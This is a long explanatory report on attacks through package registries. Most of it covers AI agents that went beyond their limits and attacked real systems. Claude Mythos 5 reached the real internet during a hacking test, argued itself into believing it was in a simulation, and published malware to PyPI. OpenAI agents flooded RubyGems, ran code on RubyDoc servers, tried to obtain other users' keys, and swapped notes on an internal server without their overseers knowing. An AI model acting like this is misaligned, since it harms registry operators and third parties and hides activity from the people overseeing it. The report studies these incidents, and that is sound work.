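This was dependency confusion aimed at one company, so "AI slopsquatting" is the wrong label. The two attacks could overlap if a model had learned a private package name from leaked code and suggested it to someone at the bank, but none of these reports describes that happening. The attacker may have used AI to write some of the names. Aboukhadijeh told Claburn that an earlier attacker had used ChatGPT to produce plausible variants of real package names. Even if this attacker did the same, it would not be slopsquatting, which relies on names that models suggest to unsuspecting users.

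The distinction affects which defence works. CloudSEK advises configuring package managers so that they can never look up private names in the public registry. Checking coding assistants' suggestions would have done little to protect T-Bank.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. OpenSourceMalware suspected a Russian, partly because the malware mentioned Russian financial companies, but that argument is much weaker if those companies were the targets. Almost every npm account in the campaign published a single package. OpenSourceMalware and Sonatype give no download figures and name no victims.

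### How serious the threat is

The main argument for taking slopsquatting seriously is that models invent the same names repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five of the tested models invented. Lanyado's 2024 study asked each model 20 questions, 100 times each, and found repetition rates for invented names of 13.6% to 24.2%, depending on the model. That is well below the 43% that Spracklen and colleagues found, but it is still enough for an attacker. The attack is also cheap, since registering a package is free and Churilov estimates that a search for invented names on the scale of the 2026 study would cost about $1,160.

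Attackers cannot use every invented name. The models Lanyado tested invented many packages for Go and .NET, but Go has no central registry, and many of the invented addresses were on sites or accounts that already belonged to someone. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" for their owners.

There is also limited evidence that attackers are not searching public sources for invented names. Churilov's list of such names was accidentally public for six months. In that time, about 1% of the names on it were registered, and so were about 1% of a comparison group that had never been published. If attackers were searching public sources, the published names should have been registered faster. The similar rates are reassuring, but the test could rule out only an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, so registrations could have tripled from 1% to 3% without the study detecting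 it. Attackers may also never have come across the list.

Most of the alarming reports come from companies that sell protection against malicious packages, so their evidence needs close scrutiny. But the small number of confirmed victims is also weak evidence of safety. Larson told Claburn that it is "difficult, and likely impossible" to count the installs that hallucinations cause unless AI companies disclose more. An investigator would need both the registry's download records and the AI company's record of the conversation. A slopsquatting attack with thousands of victims would probably have been discovered anyway, as the LiteLLM compromise was, but a few installs at a time could easily go unnoticed.

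## Claude Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 found its package's name much as Eriksen found react-codeshift, in written instructions that named an unregistered package. It published malware under that name, whereas Eriksen's package was empty. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described the incident as mostly an operational mistake, but on 9 September, after a much longer investigation, it put a good deal of the blame on the model.

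### A hacking exercise with a real internet connection

Anthropic had given the model a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill in which the contestant breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercise around a fictional company. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic ran the model without the safeguards that stop its released models from helping with cyberattacks, as is usual in tests of what a model can do, but the model still had its ordinary safety training.

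The session lasted 1,881 actions (commands or other tool uses). By action 30, the model had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a way onto the real internet. It also found what looked like the fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which told them to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Between actions 60 and 69, it decided to register the missing name, put malicious code in the package and wait for the company's machines to install it.

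Anthropic is unsure whether Irregular intended this as the solution, but thinks it plausible. The plan alone is therefore weak evidence against the model, since it might have been the right answer on a sealed copy of PyPI. But the model carried it out on the real PyPI, despite plenty of evidence that it was real.

The model came close to recognising this before it had done any damage. At action 81 it remarked that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then became fairly confident, for poor reasons, that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the environment. A model's training data always ends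 before people use the model, so in the real world it should see a later date than it expects.

PyPI's sign-up checks then delayed the model for most of the session. At one point it tried and failed to get money, using credentials for payment services and looking for cryptocurrency. It eventually got past the checks, opened an account and published the package at around action 1,400. In its July report, Anthropic wrote that a human contestant who had gone to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

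### What happened on PyPI

OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026) identifies the package as mlflow-ui and lists three versions, 2.7.1 to 2.7.3. The package posed as part of MLflow, a popular machine-learning tool. The record dates from 18 July 2026 and now attributes the package to Anthropic's AI agent.

Outsiders had worked out the package's name before Anthropic published its second report. According to *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), a member of an online group that tracks agents' activity had named mlflow-ui in a document written about a month before 6 September. Hakan then checked the claim against public download counts and PyPI's log, and both matched Anthropic's description. The security company Aikido had also suggested an identification, but it is unproven, and OSV's attribution counts against it.

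Sources disagree about how long the package was available. Anthropic first said roughly an hour, then about 90 minutes, and on 10 September corrected that to less than an hour. According to Hakan, PyPI's log shows that the registry quarantined the project within 18 minutes. OSV's record fits the shorter figure, since its publication time is 11:43 UTC, 16 minutes after the project was created according to the timestamp Hakan quotes. Anthropic's latest figure is therefore correct, but the actual time was probably much closer to 18 minutes than to an hour.

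It is also unclear who or what stopped the package. Anthropic's July report credits PyPI's automatic security systems, while *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits a security expert in Vienna with spotting the malware and warning of it. Both could be right if an outside warning triggered an automatic quarantine.

Fifteen outside systems ran the package. Hakan found 19 downloads by pip that day, which is consistent with 15 systems if a few fetched more than one version. The real MLflow package had 778,243 downloads on the same day. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them.

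One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database. The model did not know the vendor existed. When scanners began installing the package, the model mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic has not named the vendor. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic Incident* that it was not StepSecurity, Sharma's company, and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

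Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, which prompted Anthropic to begin searching its old test records on 23 July. Anthropic found the PyPI incident on 24 July, six days after the upload, in a search of about 141,000 test runs. That search also found two other incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

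### Two diagnoses

In July, Anthropic attributed the three incidents mainly to faults in the test software and in how people had run it, and less to a failure of alignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. It argued that it had told the models they had no internet access, and that hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that they had left the simulation. The models had also kept to their assigned task, and the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic conceded that Claude Mythos 5 had gone too far, whatever the model believed about its environment.

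This diagnosis depended on taking the model's stated belief at face value. If the model sincerely and reasonably thought it was in a simulation, sealing the test environment properly would solve most of the problem. But if the model formed that belief because it was pushing to finish the task, it could do the same in other settings, and a better-sealed environment would only hide the problem.

Anthropic's interim post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, still cited the operational failure but added two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September report renamed the first "biased reasoning", meaning that the model read evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing. It called the second "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not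 have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

The two diagnoses are compatible, because the misconfiguration explains how the model could reach PyPI and the alignment problems explain why it went through with the upload. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended.

A separate incident suggests that the misconfiguration was not the only cause. In nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

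### The same evidence out of context

To test whether the model could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, which Anthropic gives as 1% of actions. (Three out of 1,881 would be far less than 1%, so Anthropic presumably assessed only a few hundred.) The model had described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases, and in the other 27% it had not addressed whether the output was real.

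The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether an output looked real, while the original model commented only when it happened to consider the matter. Unlike the fresh copies, the original model had also read a prompt saying, falsely, that there was no internet access. It had some reason to trust the prompt, so it could reasonably read an ambiguous sign as a realistic detail of a simulation. Reading hundreds of signs that way is much harder to excuse. At some point the model should have trusted the evidence over the prompt, or at least tested whether it had internet access, which it never did systematically.

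The internal research model did run such tests in its own incident, but after spending about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the question, it wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Its bias was milder. It labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a fresh copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece labelled 66% as real.

Anthropic also stopped the Claude Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to the upload. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The model became more certain that nothing was real even as it gathered more evidence to the contrary.

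Acknowledgement also changed sharply for reasons unrelated to new evidence. When an agent's history grows too long, software condenses it into a summary. Acknowledgement fell to nearly zero after the first summary, around action 870, and rose to about 40% after the second, around action 1,690. The answers evidently depended a lot on what was in the model's working history at the time.

The model's answers also changed with irrelevant details of the question. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under ordinary conditions and 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. It was also slightly less likely to admit harm just after a dangerous action than after a harmless one (13% against 17%), but Anthropic treats this difference as only weak evidence of rationalisation.

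When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it would proceed at those odds, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. The evidence had not changed between the two answers, so they can't both have been honest reports of what the model believed.

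### Editing the evidence

A model's answers about its own beliefs may be unreliable. Resampling avoids part of this problem. Anthropic rewound the transcript to a chosen action, changed something in it, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model went ahead only because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that it was on the real internet should have made it less likely to do so.

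Anthropic tried this at action 58, when the model was still exploring and had done nothing harmful, and at action 67, just before it committed to the upload. In some reruns Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as realistic certificate details, and in others signs of a fake one. At action 67, the real signs raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%, whichever signs Anthropic had added. At action 58 that share ranged from 74% to 89%, again without a significant difference between the conditions. In one rerun the model wrote that PyPI's index looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

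When Anthropic added a line stating plainly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

This last result gives the July diagnosis some support. A model that cared nothing about real harm would have ignored the statement as well, so the model's beliefs made some difference. But people and agents are seldom told that a system is real. A model that holds back only when it is certain of this will go ahead in most situations where caution matters, which is roughly what Anthropic means by recklessness.

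Momentum may be part of the explanation. In another set of reruns, Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 55% if it had taken one turn since, 45% after two turns and 40% after three, even though it could still see the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

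Resampling also weakened an argument from July, when Anthropic had taken some comfort from the internal research model's decision to stop when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original outcome looks at least partly lucky.

Individual percentages from these experiments may be off, because another Claude model simulated the tools' replies in the longer reruns and language models did most of the grading. Every rerun also began partway through the original session, so the model may just have been continuing what it had already started. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, since each condition had the same graders and starting point, and the argument that the model was reckless rests mainly on these comparisons.

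### Weak signs of hidden doubt

Anthropic also looked inside the model for unstated doubts. One tool measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps", which the model had not written there, appeared at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

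A second tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns the model's internal activity into a paragraph of plain English. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's paragraph suggested that the environment was real. At one point, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the tool's paragraph described a real one.

This evidence is too weak to show that the model knew the truth and hid it. The second tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic gives no control figure for the 19%. The tool also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had told Anthropic that its actions were harmless. But if a model is writing an argument that its environment is simulated, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply summarise the text. Anthropic calls the results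 inconclusive on their own. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and no attempt to conceal what it had done.

However, the diagnosis does not depend on the model having hidden knowledge. A model that talks itself into a convenient belief can do as much damage as one that lies, and may be harder to catch because its written reasoning will look sincere. The reasoning in this case would have fooled one of Anthropic's monitors.

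### Whether newer models would do it again

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos 5 and several other models the original Claude Mythos 5 transcript up to action 67 and let each take a single turn. Claude Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, always declined. These results are encouraging but limited, because the other models were responding to Claude Mythos 5's earlier actions rather than their own, and each had only one turn in which to go wrong.

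To test this behavior more fully, Anthropic built simulated versions of the situation. The capture-the-flag version could not be solved within its stated scope, but a simulated internet gave the model ways to cheat, such as publishing a malicious package. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, which could be planting a malicious package, faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set of tests used ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

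| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture the flag) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (ordinary work) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the first column, Anthropic presents the rates of about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as an improvement. Both are better than Claude Mythos 5's rate, but the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The first column is therefore stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving. The second column looks more like progress. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model there too, although its own chart shows a higher rate for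 Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic warns against taking the capture-the-flag rates literally. Another AI system ran each scenario and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic also has reservations about using the results to rank its models precisely.

These tests are also hard to interpret because the models really were in a simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had said, correctly, that the environment was fake. Claude Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. If a test contains signs that it is simulated, such as messages that read as if a language model wrote them, a model that notices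 them has not reasoned badly. Such a test cannot easily distinguish a model that would attack real systems from one that correctly recognizes a simulation.

That does not make the results harmless. Claude Mythos 5 also justified its attack on the real PyPI by saying it was in a simulation, and it was wrong. A model that treats attacks as acceptable in simulations can attack a real system when it mistakes that system for a simulation.

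### Where the behaviour came from

Anthropic did not find a definite cause. It did find that in about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training tasks, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the websites or applications were fake. Most of these cases came from a group of computer-use tasks. Design flaws made some of those tasks impossible to solve, and the model tried guessing passwords and inventing data instead. The websites were in fact fake, so this did no damage. The excuses became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them, but they were still more common in Claude Mythos 5 than in most other recent models.

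Anthropic's choice of which version of Claude Mythos 5 to release probably made things worse. It had trained two versions, one of which practised on some tasks that were impossible for legitimate reasons, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and its staff found the version trained without them much more usable, so it released that version even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

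A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Claude Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of alignment tasks. It then scored the result for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks 2.8. On a larger set of tests with the same scale, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. However, several older models scored worse than Claude Mythos 5, so biased reasoning alone can't explain why it was so much more willing to cause harm in the capture-the-flag test.

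### Independent checks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models. Its second account has some credibility because it was much harsher on the model than the first, but outside confirmation would still be valuable. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR was to have wide access to transcripts and to staff, who could share confidential information with it. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

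METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October it published a separate work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That fairly light review was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, without the access promised for the incident investigation, so it can't be used to check the PyPI case.

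Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI session, which Hakan says is 1,022 pages long. Anyone can use it to check the order of events and what the model wrote at each step, but they would need access to the model itself to check the claims about its internal activity.

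## OpenAI's agents and the flood of packages on RubyGems

Two months before Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, agents run by OpenAI submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems in two days, and RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days. The public did not learn that the agents were OpenAI's until 11 September 2026, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx reported it in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Von Arx runs the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit.

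Anthropic had a complete transcript of its incident, but Kitts and colleagues had only the public packages and what they learned from talking to RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, a site that generates documentation for Ruby packages. They can show fairly well what the packages did, but they do not know why the agents chose this approach or whether it worked.

### Six weeks of activity

Kitts and colleagues date the earliest package from an OpenAI agent to 5 May and the first with "oai" in its name to 8 May. The flood came on 11 and 12 May. The agents had found a way around RubyGems' email confirmation, which let them open many accounts. On 12 May RubyGems disabled new registrations, describing the traffic as an ongoing distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a site more requests than it can handle. The next day it reported that the spam had stopped and that it had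 removed more than 500 malicious packages. It reopened registration on 16 May.

The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May, and another 83 on 18 June. According to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), the June batch took three hours. That is about 28 packages an hour, compared with an average of at least 42 an hour during the two-day flood in May.

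### What the packages were for

A group of packages that Socket named GemStuffer puzzled security companies in May. The packages contained scripts that copied pages from British councils' websites, packed them into new, valid gems and published those gems on RubyGems. Socket said the packages did "not appear designed for mass developer compromise" and that many had few or no downloads, according to The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026). The copied pages included meeting calendars and agendas from the London boroughs of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Anyone could have read them in a browser, so an ordinary thief had no reason to collect them this way.

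The behaviour makes more sense if the agents had web research to do and could not freely browse the web. RubyDoc.info automatically builds documentation for new gems, and the agents exploited this to run their own code on its servers, which could fetch the council pages. Once a page was inside a gem on RubyGems, an agent could presumably download it like any other package and so read the page, though slowly and indirectly.

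One agent described its code in a comment as a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs via rubydoc.info worker". ("Exfil" is short for exfiltration, the covert copying of data out of a system.) The agent was collecting a council's public papers and may have borrowed these terms from the security code it had learned from, so the comment is not necessarily a confession. Claude Mythos 5's remarks about its own situation were a poor guide to what it would do, and a single comment is even weaker evidence.

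On 12 May the agents tried to obtain other users' API keys through a flaw in RubyGems that nobody had yet reported. In June they tested ways of reaching a county dataset from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They also tried to store data in RubyGems' webhooks, which send automatic notices to addresses a user chooses.

The agents used the registry and its documentation service as tools, and most of the harm fell on the people who run those services. The packages did not depend on a person installing them by mistake, unlike those in slopsquatting or in the trap that Claude Mythos 5 set for a fictional company's developers.

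### Whose agents they were

The most visible clue to OpenAI's involvement is in the packages' labels. Hundreds have "oai" in their names, fifteen give "oai" as the author, and one lists a Gmail address beginning with "openaixyz". Anyone could have written these labels, so they prove little on their own. But someone trying to frame OpenAI would probably have chosen something more noticeable than "oai" in a string of random characters.

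Kitts and colleagues also ran some of the packages through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which rated them 100% AI-generated. They acknowledge that this suggests the packages came from agents, but not that the agents were OpenAI's. It may not even show that agents were involved, since human attackers also use language models to write code. The speed of the uploads is also weak evidence of agents. Several package names end in what appear to be Unix timestamps, which count the seconds since the start of 1970. Five packages, apparently variants of a single test, have timestamps within 33 seconds of one another early on 12 May. A person could have worked that fast with a simple script.

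The better evidence comes from a German wiki. A week before the RubyGems report, Kitts, Larsen, Von Arx and a fourth researcher showed that agents on a web research task were exchanging messages through public wikis. The agents spent weeks swapping thousands of messages to collaborate on the task, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

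The agents that published on RubyGems in June were trying to reach 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. In May they sought different files, mostly from British councils, but used the same methods to retrieve them. In all, 1,397 packages mention r.jina.ai, a public service that turns web pages into plain text, which the wiki agents had used heavily. Many also mention example.com, an address reserved for examples, which the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post. In a short post named after the report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) found this overlap the most convincing part of the case.

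The evidence linking the packages to OpenAI's agents is convincing for June, because two unrelated groups would be very unlikely to want the same 49 files. But the June agents published only 83 packages. The evidence is weaker for the 2,000 or so published in May, because anyone can use r.jina.ai and programmers use example.com all the time. Several of the May packages have names that combine "oai" with "lamb", presumably short for Lambeth, so the packages with OpenAI's initials and the ones fetching council pages probably had the same source. The timing also supports the link, since Kitts and colleagues first saw OpenAI's agents try to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day the flood began.

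The case was circumstantial, as Kitts and colleagues said themselves, until OpenAI responded.

### What OpenAI and RubyGems said

OpenAI confirmed the incident. A spokesperson said its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, say researchers* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News. OpenAI said this appeared to have been part of a training run, and that it was in touch with RubyGems to review what had happened.

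OpenAI's admission settles the main question, because the company can read its agents' transcripts and had no obvious reason to admit to something they had not done. But it did not say how many of the packages were theirs, so the figure of more than 2,000 still rests on the researchers' work.

"Benign" is a fair description of the agents' tasks, such as looking up a council's meeting calendar, but not of their methods, which included running code on another organisation's servers and trying to get hold of strangers' keys. The statement mentions neither of these. An agent can do a great deal of damage while carrying out a harmless task, so calling the task benign does not answer the complaint from RubyGems' staff and Kitts and colleagues.

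In its own update on 11 September, RubyGems said its investigation had found no evidence that the attempts succeeded, Geo News reported. RubyGems also said it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages in what it called a "spam-publishing campaign".

The second of these statements does not contradict OpenAI's, because the two companies were looking at different records. OpenAI had the transcripts, while RubyGems could see only accounts, network addresses and uploaded files, and an agent's upload can look just like that of a person with a script. RubyGems was being careful about what it could prove from its own records, and its uncertainty is hardly evidence against OpenAI's admission about its own agents.

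The finding about the keys is only partly reassuring. Willison identifies the flaw as the one RubyGems described in its July advisory. RubyGems had by then found no malicious use of a leaked key in its access logs, but it warned that the logs covered only a recent period. It is unclear whether that period went back to 12 May, and a thief's actions would have appeared under the rightful owner's name anyway. RubyGems revoked all keys of the affected kind on 23 July, so any that the agents had obtained stopped working then.

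### Why the counts differ

Reports of the incident give at least four figures for the number of packages. They are compatible, because they measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from Maciej Mensfeld, who works on RubyGems' security team and is a product manager at the security company Mend.io. He said during the clean-up that the team had already removed more than 120 malicious packages, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026).

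| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120 | Mensfeld | Malicious packages removed at an early stage of the clean-up |
| More than 150 | Socket | Packages in the GemStuffer group, which collected council pages |
| More than 500 | RubyGems | Malicious packages removed, as reported on 13 May |
| More than 2,000 | Kitts and colleagues | All packages that agents submitted on 11 and 12 May |

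Socket's figure of 150 covers only part of the flood. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), Socket noted that GemStuffer showed the "same abuse pattern" as the wider spam campaign. Later writers used the name GemStuffer for the whole incident, so readers can easily mistake 150 for the total.

The gap between 500 and 2,000 is harder to explain. RubyGems gave its figure as a minimum on the day it said the spam had stopped, and it may have removed more packages afterwards. It was also counting malicious packages, while the larger figure includes everything the agents submitted, some of which may have been plain junk. Kitts and colleagues write of "hundreds of malicious packages" in one place and of more than 2,000 submissions in another. The larger figure is the better measure of the flood's size, and 500 is closer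 to the number of packages that RubyGems judged dangerous, though nobody has published a full list that would reconcile the two.

### What it cost RubyGems and its users

The clearest harm was that RubyGems closed registration from 12 to 16 May, so anyone who wanted to publish a first Ruby package had to wait. According to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, people who already had accounts could still publish, and the attack did not compromise any existing package. Installing a package does not require an account, so most Ruby programmers probably noticed nothing.

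Mensfeld wrote on 12 May that the registry's team had "been on this for hours". They had to find and remove the packages, deal with the accounts that had published them and work out what the exploits did, all while new packages kept arriving. Nobody has said how many hours the work took. Separately, strangers' code had run on RubyDoc.info's servers, and its operators could not tell from the outside what the agents had been trying to do.

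Closing registration also shut out new users who had nothing to do with the agents. RubyGems said it would tighten its limits on how quickly accounts can act. The closure coincided with the end of the flood and may have caused it, but the agents may have stopped for another reason, such as the end of a training run.

There is little sign of harm to people who install packages. Few of the GemStuffer gems had many downloads, and their names would not have attracted anyone looking for a real tool. That was partly luck, because the agents got thousands of packages onto a public registry within two days and could have used the same accounts to publish code that was dangerous to install.

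### Four months without an explanation

For four months, the people who had cleaned up after the agents did not know where the packages had come from. In May it was reasonable to assume that somebody with a grudge against the registry had published them. Mensfeld had said that the packages were "mostly targeting us", and Risky Business' *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described an attack on RubyGems' engineers and staff. Cybersecurity Help also assumed an attack, but it took "us" to mean Mend.io, Mensfeld's employer, and named the wrong victim.

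Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, quotes Kitts and colleagues as saying they understood from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. OpenAI does not appear to have disputed this.

Willison saw two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its logs, even after the Hugging Face intrusion in July and the discovery of the wikis, or it knew and decided not to contact RubyGems. "Both of these are bad!" he wrote. A milder version of the first is that OpenAI was working through its old records and had not yet reached May. Its spokesperson did say that a broader review of agent activity during training and evaluation was continuing. The second explanation is also plausible, because Reuters reported that OpenAI had kept the wiki incident secret while it dealt with the aftermath of Hugging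 Face. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

Anthropic disclosed its PyPI incident 12 days after the upload. It did better than OpenAI, but by less than the dates suggest, because it looked only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

The delay probably kept RubyGems from fixing the flaw sooner. The agents tried to use it on 12 May, and it remained open until 9 July, three days after Luke Marshall of Truffle Security independently found and reported it. If OpenAI had noticed the attempt and warned RubyGems at once, RubyGems could have closed the flaw about eight weeks earlier. The attempt also left traces in public packages, which is how Kitts and colleagues found it, so someone reading those packages closely in May might have found it too. But RubyGems' staff were then trying to stop the flood of packages, and they had no reason to suspect that OpenAI held the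 rest of the evidence.

An earlier warning might also have prevented the 83 packages in June. By then the agents had been publishing on RubyGems, on and off, for more than six weeks.

### A message board on an internal package server

In the same weeks, OpenAI's agents were misusing OpenAI's own package store. Companies often run a private server that supplies packages to their machines, so the machines do not have to contact public registries directly. OpenAI used a product called Artifactory for this.

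The trouble began with two faulty tasks. On 8 May, by Willison's account, an agent without internet access received a task that depended on a Google Drive link. The agent tried to attack Artifactory and failed, but found that it could save files there. A few days later, another agent got stuck because somebody had left a key file out of its task. It saved a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had the file. Agents browsing the server's file listings read the notes and began to add their own. Kitts and colleagues date the first note to 12 May, the day RubyGems closed registration.

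It is unclear whether any of the same agents were involved in both places, but they had made similar discoveries. A package store keeps a file under a chosen name and gives it to anyone who requests it, so agents can use it to save information or post messages, even when the file isn't software.

On 26 May the agents, which had already been exchanging notes, managed for the first time to make Artifactory fetch outside content for them. This gave them indirect access to the internet. Kitts and colleagues report that agents also used Ruby packages to attack the server. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes how agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was saying publicly that its agents had breached its own systems before Hugging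 Face's.

An internal store is much easier to clean up than a public registry. Normally only the company's own machines can download from it, so the company can find the copies and delete them. No mirrors around the world copy its contents, and no outside services are notified of new packages. The company also has both the server's logs and the agents' transcripts, whereas for the May packages RubyGems had the logs and OpenAI had the transcripts. And when the server goes down, the company that trained the agents is the one affected, so it has a good reason to prevent a repeat.

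But files on an internal store can reach readers who are more likely to act on them. Hardly anybody downloaded the agents' packages from RubyGems, while the notes on Artifactory reached other agents that were looking for help and could use it. Redwood Research, which investigated the events of 7 to 13 July without payment from OpenAI, found that agents had used the unsanctioned message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face over several days. Deleting every note from OpenAI's server afterwards would not have undone that attack.

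## How quickly registries find and remove packages

PyPI (2025) reported in its annual review that it handled 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours, 92% within a day and all of them within four days. That is fast for a registry with one full-time safety engineer. But the figures don't show how long malware stays up, because PyPI measures from when somebody reports a package, which may have been live for minutes or years by then.

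### Scanning

On all the main registries, a package goes live before any person has looked at it, so users can install a malicious package before anyone finds it. RubyGems describes its detection process in the most detail. Haught explains in *How RubyGems.org Protects Our Community’s Critical OSS Infrastructure* that software reads and runs the code in every uploaded gem, then gives the gem a risk score. A member of the security team reviews the high-scoring gems by hand. When the software improves, it rescans older gems and sometimes finds malware that it missed the first time.

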